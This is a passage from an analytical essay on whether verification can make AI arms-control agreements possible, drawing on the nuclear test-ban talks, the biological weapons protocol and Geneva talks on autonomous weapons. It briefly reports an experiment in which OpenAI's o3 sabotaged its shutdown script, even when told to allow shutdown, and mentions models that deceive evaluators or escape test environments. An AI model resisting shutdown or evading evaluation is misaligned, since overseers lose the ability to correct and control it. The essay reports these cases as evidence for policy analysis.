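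If Vaynman is right, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could make a closely monitored AI agreement more likely, even if nobody knew whether the new leader was friendlier. Waiting for the two governments to trust each other might mean missing the opportunity.

### How American law turns doubt into a demand

An American president who is satisfied with an agreement's verification still has to satisfy Congress. Title 22, section 2577 of the United States Code requires the secretary of state to report to Congress on how well the United States can verify each part of a concluded arms control agreement. If that ability later declines significantly, the secretary must report that too. Senior members of the foreign affairs committees can request a similar assessment of a proposal during negotiations.

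The law also requires the secretary to assume in these reports that the other side could use every method of concealment the agreement does not expressly prohibit, and could change its normal practices to make verification harder. This would give negotiators of an AI agreement a strong reason to prohibit concealment. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, for example, an operator could disguise a training run's power use. Unless the agreement banned such disguises, the secretary would have to assume that China might use them, and would therefore give a lower official estimate of how well power meters work.

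If the president submits the agreement as a treaty, the Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. When all 100 vote, 34 can block it, so the treaty has to reassure some fairly suspicious senators as well as the average one. Suppose the loss from being cheated is −20, the middle senator puts the chance that China will cheat at 20 percent, and the 67th most willing senator, whose vote decides the matter, puts it at 50 percent. By the victim's formula, the middle senator needs a 71 percent chance of detection and the 67th needs 93 percent.

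The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on October 13, 1999, by a vote of 48 to 51, short of the two-thirds majority needed for approval. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size and provides for inspections and a worldwide network of monitoring stations. The two sides disagreed about which violations would be militarily significant. Opponents argued that the network could miss very small or muffled explosions, and supporters replied that a test too small to detect would do little for another country's arsenal.

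But verification was only one of the objections. Many opponents believed that the United States might someday need to test its own warheads to keep them reliable. Richard Lugar, a Republican senator who had supported many arms control agreements, opposed this one on both grounds. Party politics also played a part, since Republican leaders had scheduled the vote at short notice and refused President Clinton's request to postpone it. Doubts about detection can therefore help defeat a treaty, but better monitoring might not have saved this one.

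The US Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988. The treaty's inspections were far more intrusive than anything in the SALT agreements, and a conservative Republican president had negotiated it, so it's hard to say whether the inspections or the president's role did more to win over skeptics.

### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments meeting in Geneva are still arguing over whether to have binding rules on military AI at all, and have not got as far as inspections. Over three years, a group of government experts drafted possible elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. Their working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A rule that kept this wording would cover any weapon able to do this, even if its owner normally operated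 it by remote control. Inspectors would then have to look for software that might never have been used.

A United Nations transcript records that the experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026. The United States and Russia had weakened it by then, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS based on Washington Post articles and a Human Rights Watch statement. Their diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable, and that a person review targets chosen by AI before an attack. The Post relied on documents and three people who knew about the closed discussions. Neither government responded to its questions.

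Some of the other deletions directly affect verification. The final report no longer mentions explainability or traceability, which are meant to let people reconstruct how a system reached a targeting decision. Inspectors would need records of that process to check compliance with a rule on human control. The report also drops references to the design and development of autonomous weapons, when inspectors could examine a weapon more easily than in a war. The text still says that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, but governments disagree about what that means. In another United Nations transcript from September, Turkey said that these words don't require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

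The November review conference then had to decide what to do with the experts' work. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal for a binding protocol, which a clear majority had supported earlier in the week, lost its substance overnight. Friday's draft still called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed sure what that term meant. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions", and its chief delegate is said to have told others that Moscow had not authorized negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

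Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. The diplomats quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, accuse Russia of deliberate obstruction but describe the Americans as looking for wording that everyone could accept. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, against about 100 countries in favor. All 128 parties to the convention must agree to a decision, so one determined opponent would have been enough to block one.

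| Position in November 2026 | States | Arguments and reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed or reluctant to accept binding rules | Russia, United States, Israel | Russia says existing humanitarian law is enough; the United States proposed taking five years to settle a mandate |
| Prefer a nonbinding agreement | Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | Turkey says the experts' work should not become the basis for a treaty |
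| Support or would accept a new protocol | China, Iran, Ukraine | In 2022 China proposed a very narrow definition of the weapons to ban |
| Want a binding treaty negotiated within a year | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Brazil says these weapons are already in use |

According to The Insider, an independent Russian news site, Moscow argues that existing law is sufficient. If so, there would be no new rules to verify, but the argument doesn't cover how anyone would check compliance with the existing ones.

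China's 2022 working paper for the talks separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. The features of an unacceptable weapon included being impossible to stop once started and being able to evolve on its own. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it and give up very little. Verification would also matter less, since a rival would gain little by cheating.

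France and Germany have supported moving toward negotiations, but both could want an agreement and still oppose making it binding. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move toward negotiations on the basis of the experts' draft, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025), which put the statement before the convention's members that November, names 44 supporters, including France and Germany.

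Neither Løvold nor the Los Angeles Times mentions a proposal for inspections from any government. Governments may still have views on the matter, since much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors and the press was mostly interested in whether there would be a treaty. ICRAC's *Working Paper #2* (2018), from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who favor a ban, calls for strong compliance measures because states could easily break the rules and might gain a military advantage by doing so. It would allow a few automatic defenses where people can't react in time, and argues that these exceptions would not be especially hard to verify if negotiators defined them narrowly. Inspectors would still have to check that a defensive system's software had not been changed to attack other targets.

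Supporters of binding rules could also leave the convention and negotiate among themselves. Wan, Tefera and colleagues recommend the Oslo Process on cluster munitions as a model. In that process, states agreed on a goal and a deadline beforehand and allowed voting, so no country had a veto. The resulting treaty has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might put pressure on those three, but it could not give any of them the right to inspect the others.

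### What Washington and Beijing say about checking AI development

The two governments have said even less about verifying limits on AI development. In September 2026 they agreed to open a dialogue on AI, and Washington proposed that each notify the other of certain AI incidents that affect national security. This would share information but set no limit for inspectors to check. Trump said that month that a leader doesn't open up access to its work, which would be hard to reconcile with allowing Chinese inspectors into American laboratories.

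On September 14, Reuters asked China's Foreign Ministry about calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI models. Its spokesman criticized "threat narratives" and vicious competition. The technology analyst Poe Zhao pointed out in an interview with The Indian Express that this answer addressed how Americans had framed the issue and took no position on any specific way of slowing down. The proposal from Anthropic's chief executive that prompted the question also included measures to preserve the American lead, so Beijing had reasons to avoid endorsing any part of it.

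Zhao expects cooperation to start with incident notification, AI agents that nobody can control, and misuse of AI by criminals and other non-state groups. Experts have also suggested discussing AI in nuclear command systems and other high-risk military settings, but he says these are not yet agreed government positions.

Each government's domestic rules give some idea of the access it is used to. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public. A non-binding Chinese safety framework also warns about models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. China's rules don't give independent evaluators continuing access to a laboratory while it develops a model, and in the United States such access was only a proposal when Zhao spoke. Under an agreement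 to monitor training, both countries would therefore have to give a rival's inspectors more access than their laws gave independent evaluators. Opening military laboratories, which don't serve the public, would be a still larger step for China.

### The case against an AI treaty

Some American critics think negotiations on verification would be harmful even if China agreed to them. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American courts and institutions would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not have to. In their view, China wants AI arms control because it is behind and plans to cheat. They believe China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would spread technology to China and its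 allies while regulation slowed the United States.

The difference between open and closed societies is a serious problem for verification. If an American laboratory broke a treaty, an employee, a journalist or a court might well expose it. The United States has fewer ways to learn about a violation in China, so it must demand more inspection. But a government that depends on secrecy has more to lose from inspection, so China can accept less of it.

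Closed states don't always cheat. The Soviet Union destroyed its declared missiles under the INF Treaty, although it had quietly transferred SS-23s to its allies. Dodge and Hochberg say that the Soviet and Russian record of compliance was extremely poor, and real violations such as the Krasnoyarsk radar support them. But they also claim both that China will cheat regardless and that it will take part only as far as doing so gives it an advantage. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because a state that weighs advantages can be deterred if it is likely enough to be caught and would lose enough as a result.

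Much depends on whether AI can be monitored, and Dodge and Hochberg say it can't. They say the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see, and that computing time, model weights and engineering talent can't be inspected or capped. According to their footnote, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing these claims, and they edited it. The section mostly asserts the claims without supporting them, though Claude's authorship doesn't make them wrong.

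Dodge and Hochberg are right about talent, and the example of the legal brief is a good objection to rules on how people use a model. It is a weaker objection to a limit on training, since inspectors could count chips and measure computation without knowing what anyone would later do with the model. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want Washington to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, which requires officials to find out where chips go and who uses them without China's help. If officials can do that reasonably well, they should be able to do it better under an agreement that required China to help.

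The evidence suggests that officials aren't controlling access to restricted chips well. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case that involved servers with restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese public tender documents found at least 11 organizations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. A chip count in China would miss chips that Chinese customers rented abroad, so an agreement would have to make cloud companies report such customers. Many of those companies are American, so Washington could check their records more easily than it could search for a hidden data center.

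The historical examples also support a narrower conclusion than the one Dodge and Hochberg draw. They describe how Germany broke the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles, but they also say that other governments knew about the violations and lacked the will to act. Better inspections would therefore not have helped. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if its members had no credible plan to restart their own programs.

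They also cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear technology for civilian purposes. Some of that technology ended up helping weapons programs, which is a good reason to be careful about sharing AI technology in exchange for restraint. The example is less relevant to an agreement that only capped training and shared no technology.

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to restrict exports and develop AI as fast as possible rather than seek a treaty. They cite estimates that American and allied control of key inputs will last five to ten years, and think good policy could make it last ten. Harack and colleagues estimate that states could verify rules on data-center computing after about five years of serious effort. If both estimates are roughly right, the United States could use its lead to develop verification, then negotiate while it still had something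 China needed. If it only raced, it would have less to offer once its lead ended.

Evidence that Dodge and Hochberg accept also suggests that racing is risky. They describe a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. The tests were contrived, as Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge, and the model is now old. But they conclude from such results that AI is developing something like a mind of its own. If that is true of military systems, a country that races to build them endangers itself as well as its rivals.

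Wan, Miars and colleagues suggest starting with a limited system. Developers of the most advanced models would report on their models, and certain events would trigger further checks, but inspectors would not get deep access to models or training data. States might accept this sooner than full inspections because it exposes less. It would not persuade Dodge and Hochberg, who would expect American companies to report honestly and Chinese companies to file false reports. Without some access, nobody could prove that expectation wrong.

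## When missing verification blocks an agreement both sides want

Governments that turn down an arms agreement often say that nobody could verify it. For that to be the actual reason, four conditions have to hold together:

- Both sides would gain more from mutual restraint than from an open race.
- At least one side would do better by cheating undetected than by complying, or its rival believes so.
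- Unilateral monitoring is too weak to expose the cheating in time.
- No cooperative monitoring satisfies both sides, because anything strong enough for one costs the other too much or exposes too many of its secrets.

Missing verification blocks an agreement when four conditions hold: both sides prefer restraint to a race, at least one would gain by cheating, they can't check compliance without inspectors, and no inspection is acceptable to both. Better inspections won't change the mind of a government that would rather race, and if neither side gains by cheating, fairly weak monitoring may reassure them both. SALT I didn't meet the third condition because satellites could check it without inspectors. The INF Treaty didn't meet the fourth because engineers designed an inspection that both sides could accept. In the version of Gan's model where successful cheating is worth 10, all four conditions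 hold, so two countries race although both would prefer restraint.

Governments act on their beliefs about these conditions, which can be wrong. The nuclear test ban talks of 1958–1963 depended partly on an estimate that scientists later found to be far too high.

### Telling explosions from earthquakes

In those talks the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to ban nuclear tests everywhere. Explosions in the air or the sea produce debris and sound waves that distant instruments can pick up, and experts from both sides largely agreed on how to monitor them. A deep underground test releases no debris at the surface, and from far away the only sign is a tremor, which an earthquake can also cause.

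*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical dispute over a comprehensive test ban treaty, describes the method experts then used to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. The method works only if the first movement stands out from the background noise, and for a small explosion it often doesn't.

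When experts met in Geneva in the summer of 1958, they had data from only one fully contained underground test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). They recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, they expected the network to identify at least 90 percent of five-kiloton events, but one-kiloton explosions only in unusually favorable conditions. Unexplained tremors might still lead to 100 requests for inspection a year, though the Soviet estimate was 20.

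The outlook worsened in January 1959, when American diplomats told their Soviet counterparts that, according to new data from Nevada, the network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, testified that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a cheater could weaken the signal by a factor of as much as 300 by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. A government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to break it.

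By the early 1970s, it was clear that Romney's estimate was badly wrong and that the true number of such earthquakes was about zero. He had overestimated how many earthquakes occur, and underestimated both how well a network could detect them and how strong a tremor an explosion of a given size would cause. American officials therefore had less reason to demand inspections than they thought, but they had to rely on the science available at the time.

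### How twenty inspections became seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed inspecting about 30 percent of unidentified seismic events, which it expected to mean 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Moscow offered three. American research then reduced the estimated number of Soviet earthquakes that might be mistaken for nuclear tests, and by late 1962 Washington was asking for eight to ten inspections.

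A misunderstanding then made things worse. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that two to four inspections would be enough, so he wrote to President Kennedy in December 1962 to accept two or three. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. No interpreter had been present at the conversations, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Khrushchev evidently thought he had met an American offer, while Kennedy thought the Soviets had not moved.

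By April 1963 the Western figure was seven. In a joint letter to Khrushchev, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote that the difference between seven and three "should not be impossible to resolve." They mentioned neutral countries' idea of a quota spread over several years, which the inspecting side could use more flexibly.

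The two sides disagreed about more than the number of inspections. The American delegate told the ENDC, the eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, that the figure of seven inspections depended on how they would be carried out. American proposals from January included low-level flights, drilling, and a search area of 700 to 800 square kilometers around each event. Moscow wanted to settle the number before the procedures, while Washington wanted to settle the procedures first because an inspection that the host could obstruct would be of little use.

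### Why each side held its figure

William Foster, who directed the US arms control agency, explained to Soviet diplomats why three inspections a year were too few. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records his argument that the United States would have to save one until the end of the year, leaving only two for the months before. He also admitted that the number was partly a political judgment.

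Three weeks later Foster told John McCone, the director of the CIA, that he expected 40 or 50 suspicious events a year and that intelligence might explain as many as half of them. He thought six inspections would be acceptable. McCone's notes, in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), also mention that an experimental American fusion bomb would need six or eight more tests to become even a weapon of limited effectiveness. At a White House meeting on February 18, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the number of suspicious events at about 60.

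These figures allow an estimate of what the extra inspections would have added. Suppose that six of the year's suspicious events are secret tests, that inspectors choose events at random, and that they recognize every test they visit. Their chance of catching at least one test is then as follows.

| Suspicious events, including six tests | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 28% | 54% |
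| 30, after intelligence has explained the rest | 50% | 83% |

The choice between three and seven inspections mattered, but neither number was obviously right. With Gan's payoffs, deterring cheating requires a 32 percent chance of detection. Three inspections would fall just short of that if there were 60 suspicious events, but would be enough if there were 30. If cheating were worth more, even seven might be too few.

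A single secret test would have been much safer for the cheater, because seven inspections among 60 events would find it only 12 percent of the time. Foster's staff accepted this risk because they thought a few tests would gain the Soviets little. McCone did not accept it, and argued in a note attached to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) that the Soviets could spread a useful series of tests over several locations and escape detection. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that inspectors would find the right spot and reach a conclusion.

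Recent history made it easier to be suspicious. The three countries had stopped testing in late 1958 without any verification. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a very large series of tests that it had obviously been preparing for some time.

Khrushchev said he wanted to limit inspections to prevent spying. When he met Western negotiators in Moscow on July 15, 1963, he compared their promises to those of a cat that says it will eat only mice and leave the bacon alone, according to *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, by the American envoy W. Averell Harriman. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, and Khrushchev replied that it would take the bacon as soon as the person looked away. Kennedy had already offered to accept any reasonable safeguard against inspectors spying on the way to a site.

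The fear was plausible, since the Soviet Union was behind in missiles and gained from American uncertainty about its forces. But it's hard to see why seven inspections would have been so much worse than three. Seven search areas of 800 square kilometers would cover 5,600 square kilometers, about one four-thousandth of Soviet territory. Inspectors could also go only where an unexplained tremor had occurred, though with dozens to choose from, they might have picked one near a site they wanted to see.

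In January 1963 Khrushchev wrote that inspections were unnecessary and that he was offering two or three only for the sake of an agreement. For him the number was a political concession, and he didn't claim to have calculated how much exposure was acceptable. His diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko told Foster that by halving its demand, Washington had shown that the earlier figure had no foundation. The reduction thus gave Moscow a reason to think the remaining demand was arbitrary too.

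### The treaty without underground tests

At the July meeting Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. He said he still wanted a complete ban, but only without inspectors, and he would still accept sealed automatic earthquake recorders on Soviet soil. Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, answered that their governments also preferred a complete ban but would accept one covering only the atmosphere, space and the sea.

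Negotiators finished the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days, closely following a Western draft from August 1962. The treaty has no verification provisions, because each party could monitor tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water by its own means. It does not ban underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

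### Whether inspections were a pretext

There is good evidence that the leaders wanted more than they got. Kennedy instructed Harriman to seek the most comprehensive ban possible. His advisers spent the February meeting discussing in secret how many inspections would expose a series of tests, which they would have had little reason to do if they had only wanted an excuse. The United States also demanded fewer inspections as the science improved.

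Khrushchev had accepted some inspections in principle, though he didn't have to. The day he withdrew that acceptance, he offered to let Western inspectors watch railroad junctions, airfields and ports for signs of a surprise attack, so he did not object to all foreign inspectors. When Harriman asked whether missile bases would be included, Khrushchev said no, as one would expect if he feared spying.

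But neither government was united. The Joint Chiefs and the Defense Department had argued in 1961 for resuming tests. McCone complained that a treaty would stop American progress without binding France or China, and inspections in the Soviet Union could not answer that objection. The Federation of American Scientists reported in March 1963 that Congress was debating whether any test ban was desirable. Richards and Zavales doubt that enough senators would have supported a complete ban even if the two governments had agreed on how many inspections to allow.

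Both sides also thought about appearances. In 1962 Kennedy considered going along with a British compromise because he expected the Soviets to reject it and take the blame. Harriman said in June 1963 that if Washington expected a refusal, it should either cancel the trip to Moscow or treat it as a propaganda exercise (State Department, *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*). During the July talks he came to think that Khrushchev mainly wanted to isolate China (State Department, *Editorial Note*). A partial treaty could do that as well as a complete one.

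Moscow also had a military reason to avoid a complete ban. A Soviet delegate said in 1961 that his country had resumed testing because the United States was ahead. An American panel had concluded in 1958 that further testing by both countries would quickly erode the American lead, so a ban would have helped preserve it.

Later events gave the strongest evidence that verification was not the only obstacle to a complete test ban. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the global network. Yet the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades, about one a week, and did not agree on the text of a complete ban until 1996.

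Most likely, the dispute over verification blocked a comprehensive test ban that Kennedy, Macmillan and perhaps Khrushchev wanted, and also suited people in Washington and Moscow who wanted to keep testing. A better inspection offer in 1963 would have settled that dispute but left at least one other obstacle, their opposition to a ban.

### The biological weapons protocol

Verification is harder to blame for the failure of the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The 1972 convention bans germ weapons but has no inspections. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and factories and to admit visitors. On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley announced that his government could not support the draft "even with changes." He also declined to endorse further talks, the Arms Control Association reported.

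In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, Mahley (2001) said that thousands of American sites, perhaps tens of thousands, could be relevant to the Biological Weapons Convention, and that their number and locations kept changing. Inspectors would see a nearly random sample of them, he said, and most visits would be in countries unlikely to cheat. He added that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce useful information.

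He also objected to what visitors might learn. The United States had the largest declared biological defense program, and detailed declarations could reveal its weaknesses. Companies also had secrets to protect. A plant's capacity indicates the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment may be what makes it efficient. A company that used its right to withhold such information might look guilty.

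Both objections could be true at the same time. The convention allows work with dangerous germs for peaceful purposes, so a violation depends largely on intent. Inspectors can see a fermenter's size and layout without learning what its owner plans to do with it, so more access could expose more secrets without doing much to improve detection.

Other experts disagreed about how much this mattered. James Leonard, a witness at a congressional hearing two weeks earlier, said that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its flaws (Mahley, 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). The Clinton administration had also doubted that anyone could fully verify the ban, but thought greater openness might still deter some violations.

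Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have failed even without Mahley's announcement. Ward had been deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, so he had an interest in spreading the blame. But several of the demands he describes appear in negotiating documents. Russia wanted the protocol to specify legitimate quantities of germs, which might have protected a secret program that stayed below them. It also wanted to bar evidence from defectors. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted to abolish the informal groups through which Western countries coordinate export controls. Pakistan wanted to let any state refuse an investigation on national security grounds.

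Several participants were suspected violators, and a state that intends to keep a secret weapons program gains nothing from an effective protocol. The United States also had little to gain, because the ban already existed and the protocol would have added only some confidence that others were obeying it. So it's doubtful that both sides wanted this agreement, though Mahley's doubts about inspections may have been sincere.

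### How to recognize a pretext

The two cases suggest several signs that a government is using verification as an excuse. One is that it won't say what would satisfy it. In the test ban talks, the United States said how many on-site inspections it wanted and lowered the number as detection improved. Mahley, by contrast, said no modification would make the protocol's methods work. He gave technical reasons, so his position doesn't prove bad faith, but it left other governments with nothing to offer.

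A government with a sincere objection should also respond to an offer that addresses it. If it fears spying, escorts, restricted routes or sealed instruments should make some difference. Khrushchev's acceptance of automatic recorders is consistent with a sincere fear of spies. But he refused even one inspection after Kennedy had offered safeguards, which is less consistent with that fear, although he may not have believed the safeguards would work.

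Some objections, such as McCone's point about France and China and the demand to abolish export controls, have nothing to do with inspections. When they come from people who can block an agreement, solving the verification problem won't be enough. The best evidence of whether verification is the real obstacle is usually what governments say in private and what they do once monitoring improves, but historians often get that evidence decades too late to help negotiators.

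A refusal to move on a number is weaker evidence than it seems. Kennedy and Macmillan pointed out in their letter that both sides hesitated to make concessions before they had a treaty. The two sides may also have misunderstood each other. Baker lists misunderstanding of each other's red lines among the reasons negotiations fail, and Dean's conversations without an interpreter are a good example.

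A government that suspects the other side's objections are a pretext can make a specific offer and ask what changes would make it acceptable. The answer is informative if the government would honor the offer. But a government can also make an offer hoping the other side will refuse it, as Kennedy's thinking in 1962 shows.

### Which conditions hold for AI

The next table applies the four conditions to the three kinds of AI agreement. Most entries are judgments about governments that have said little on the subject.

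| Condition | Human control of weapons | Limit on autonomous weapons | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides gain from restraint | Probably, for nuclear launch; unclear for other attacks | Apparently not for Russia; doubtful for the United States | Unknown |
| Undetected cheating pays | Doubtful for nuclear launch; likely where speed decides a battle | Likely | Likely, unless leaders fear losing control of the system |
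| Unilateral monitoring is too weak | Yes | Yes, for software | Yes for hidden sites under a low limit; perhaps not for the largest runs |
| No cooperative monitoring satisfies both | Probably | Probably, but nobody has tested it | Unknown |

Missing verification may not block an agreement on nuclear launch, because a government doesn't clearly gain by cheating. If it secretly let software order a nuclear attack, it would save a few minutes but risk starting a war by mistake. If leaders see it that way, they can agree to keep humans in control even though nobody can check. In ordinary combat, a faster response could be a large advantage, so the lack of verification is a more serious obstacle.

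Talks on autonomous weapons stall before verification becomes an issue, because even perfect inspections would not persuade a government to join if it wants to keep the weapons. If Russia and the United States came to want a limit, verification would probably become the main difficulty, since a state can load new software onto a weapon after the inspectors leave.

Missing verification is most likely to block an agreement to limit AI training, provided that China and the United States both want a limit. Dodge and Hochberg deny that the two countries share that interest. Daley, who proposes a duty to declare large training runs, writes in War on the Rocks that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

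Nobody yet knows whether any cooperative monitoring would satisfy both countries, but trials of the kind Daley proposes could help answer the question. Neither government has named monitoring terms it would accept, whereas in the test-ban talks the United States asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. It's therefore too early to accuse either government of using verification as a pretext for refusing an agreement on training.

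### Limiting only what can be seen

The quickest way around a verification problem is to leave out whatever nobody can monitor, as the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty did. The treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere and most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public. But weapons development continued through underground tests. The Joint Chiefs had made an extensive program of such tests a condition of their support for the treaty. Khrushchev told Harriman that a test ban would not stop the arms race.

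Another way to narrow an agreement is to limit something that is easy to measure. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests that produced tremors above magnitude 4.75, which American experts then associated with explosions of about 20 kilotons. Later research found that it would take about 10 kilotons to reach that magnitude in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site, where the ground carried the signal better. Neither government knew that the limit would have restricted Soviet tests about four times as tightly as American ones.

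A limit on training compute has a similar weakness, because it restricts the computation used to train a model and not what the model can do. If one country's algorithms were four times as efficient as its rival's, it could train a model within the limit that the rival would need four times the permitted computation to match. Both sides might be unable to tell which of them the limit favored.

An AI agreement on this pattern might cover only the largest training runs, in data centers that satellites can find. It might limit the number or size of armed drones but not their software. Governments could verify such limits sooner, but smaller training runs and software upgrades would continue, and developers would have a new reason to look for methods that need less computation. As with underground testing, work would tend to shift to areas the agreement didn't cover.

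### Improving the monitoring first

The other way out is to improve monitoring before insisting on a full agreement. In 1959 an American panel recommended that the government spend about $18 million a year on seismology, up from about $0.7 million. It did, and the research produced a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, as well as instruments in deep boreholes that picked up signals five to ten times more clearly. Researchers also cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. That was a large part of why Washington could demand fewer inspections.

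Research can also show that verification is harder than expected. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton bomb about 350 meters underground in New Mexico. Analysts estimated from the tremors that the source was about 130 kilometers deep, where only an earthquake could have occurred. Under Moscow's proposed criteria, inspectors would have had no right to visit the site. Studies of AI monitoring will presumably also find new ways to cheat, and opponents of an agreement will cite them.

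The greatest harm from missing verification is delay. While seismologists improved their methods, the nuclear powers kept building weapons, and they tested more of them in 1962 than in any other year. By the time the monitoring was good enough, Kennedy was dead and Khrushchev had lost power. Harack and colleagues think verification for AI would need five years. AI developers could make a great deal of progress in that time, and hidden training might need less computation by then.

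Baker would reduce the delay by starting with an incomplete verification system for AI and giving it the authority to expand quickly. All the strongest nuclear monitoring systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country, and the United States and the Soviet Union tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones. However, an early system has gaps, like those Iraq exploited, and governments may rely on it too much.

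Governments can also combine the two approaches. The American proposal of February 1960 would have banned the underground tests that instruments could then identify, and would have started joint research to lower the limit over time. The Soviet Union accepted most of it within weeks, but did not agree to a quota of inspections and wanted both sides to suspend smaller tests during the research. An AI agreement that began with the largest training runs would raise the same question of whether to suspend smaller runs while research on verifying them continued.

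## What states agree to without verification

Governments sign many agreements that nobody checks, often for good reasons. Without monitoring, the formula for a possible victim of cheating reduces to a simple test. Signing is at least as good as racing if the chance that the rival will cheat is no higher than

(C − R) / (C − S),

where C is the payoff of mutual restraint, R of an open race and S of being cheated. The table keeps Gan's values of 2.5 for C and 1.0 for R. Only the first value of S is Gan's.

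| Payoff of being cheated (S) | Highest suspicion at which signing without monitoring makes sense |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 79% |
| −4 | 23% |
| −20 | 7% |
| −100 | 1.5% |

The more a state would lose if its rival cheated, the more it has to trust that rival before signing an agreement without verification, from very little trust when the loss would be small to almost complete trust when it fears ruin. In either case, it has to guess how the rival will behave when nobody is watching.

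### When a promise is enough

Some bans last because states gain little by breaking them. The 1977 convention against hostile manipulation of the environment has no inspectors but has caused few disputes, probably because armies have found little use for artificial storms and droughts. A state can also tolerate being cheated if it has other protection, as a nuclear power does when it gives up a lesser weapon.

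A government may also promise something it intended to do anyway. Such a promise requires no sacrifice and changes little at first, though it may make a later change of policy more embarrassing.

Other violations are obvious once they happen. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let states keep stocks of it, and many did so to be able to retaliate. It needed no inspectors to search for hidden gas, because the victims of an attack would know. But knowing about a violation doesn't stop it if nobody responds. United Nations investigators confirmed in 1984 that gas had been used against Iranian troops, yet Iraq went on using it until the war ended in 1988. With some weapons, the victim would also find out too late. If a cyberattack disabled a country's nuclear forces, the country would know that its rival had cheated but might no longer be able to respond.

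### From the 2023 declaration to the Biden–Xi statement

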